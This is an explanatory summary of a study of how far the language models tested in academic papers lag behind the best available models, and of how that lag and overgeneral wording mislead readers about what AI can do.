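Many people learn what AI can do from academic papers, which often test models that are well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap in *Frontier Lag* (2026). They identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They compared the ECI score of each paper's models with that of the best public model at the time of the test.

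The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. At that pace, the median paper was about a year behind when its researchers ran their tests, before any delay in publication. The gap grew by about four points a year.

That estimate depends on guesses about when the tests took place, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available gave a date. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and had a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about four months at the same pace. These papers may have come from more careful researchers who also chose better models, so the typical gap probably lies between the two estimates. Even a four-month gap matters, because a single release can improve scores as much as Mythos Preview did.

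Some of the gap comes from researchers choosing a cheaper version of a model when its developer already offered a stronger one. They may also test the model without tools or extended reasoning. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models, and 2.2% of the abstracts, stated whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how these choices could combine with a calculation in which a model retains only about 12% of its best performance. But several steps in that calculation change the model as well as the setting, so the figure does not measure how much performance is lost through poor elicitation.

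The wording of papers makes the problem worse. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A reader may be told that AI fails at medical diagnosis when the paper shows only that a small, older model failed without tools. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so we don't know how many conclusions would change with a current model, and some weaknesses may well persist.

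An outdated result can leave readers more surprised than if they had read nothing. A reader might think there is a 30% chance that a current model can do a task, then lower this to 10% after reading that AI fails at it. If a current model can in fact do the task, learning this will bring 3.3 bits of surprise instead of 1.7. The result may have been accurate for the model tested, but it moved the reader's estimate in the wrong direction. Forecasters who worked from outdated scores on Cybench and METR's tasks had the same problem, although they were following AI closely. Doctors, lawyers and officials who rely on journals are less likely to notice that the models have changed. Stating the model, its settings and the test date in the abstract would at least let them see how old the evidence is.
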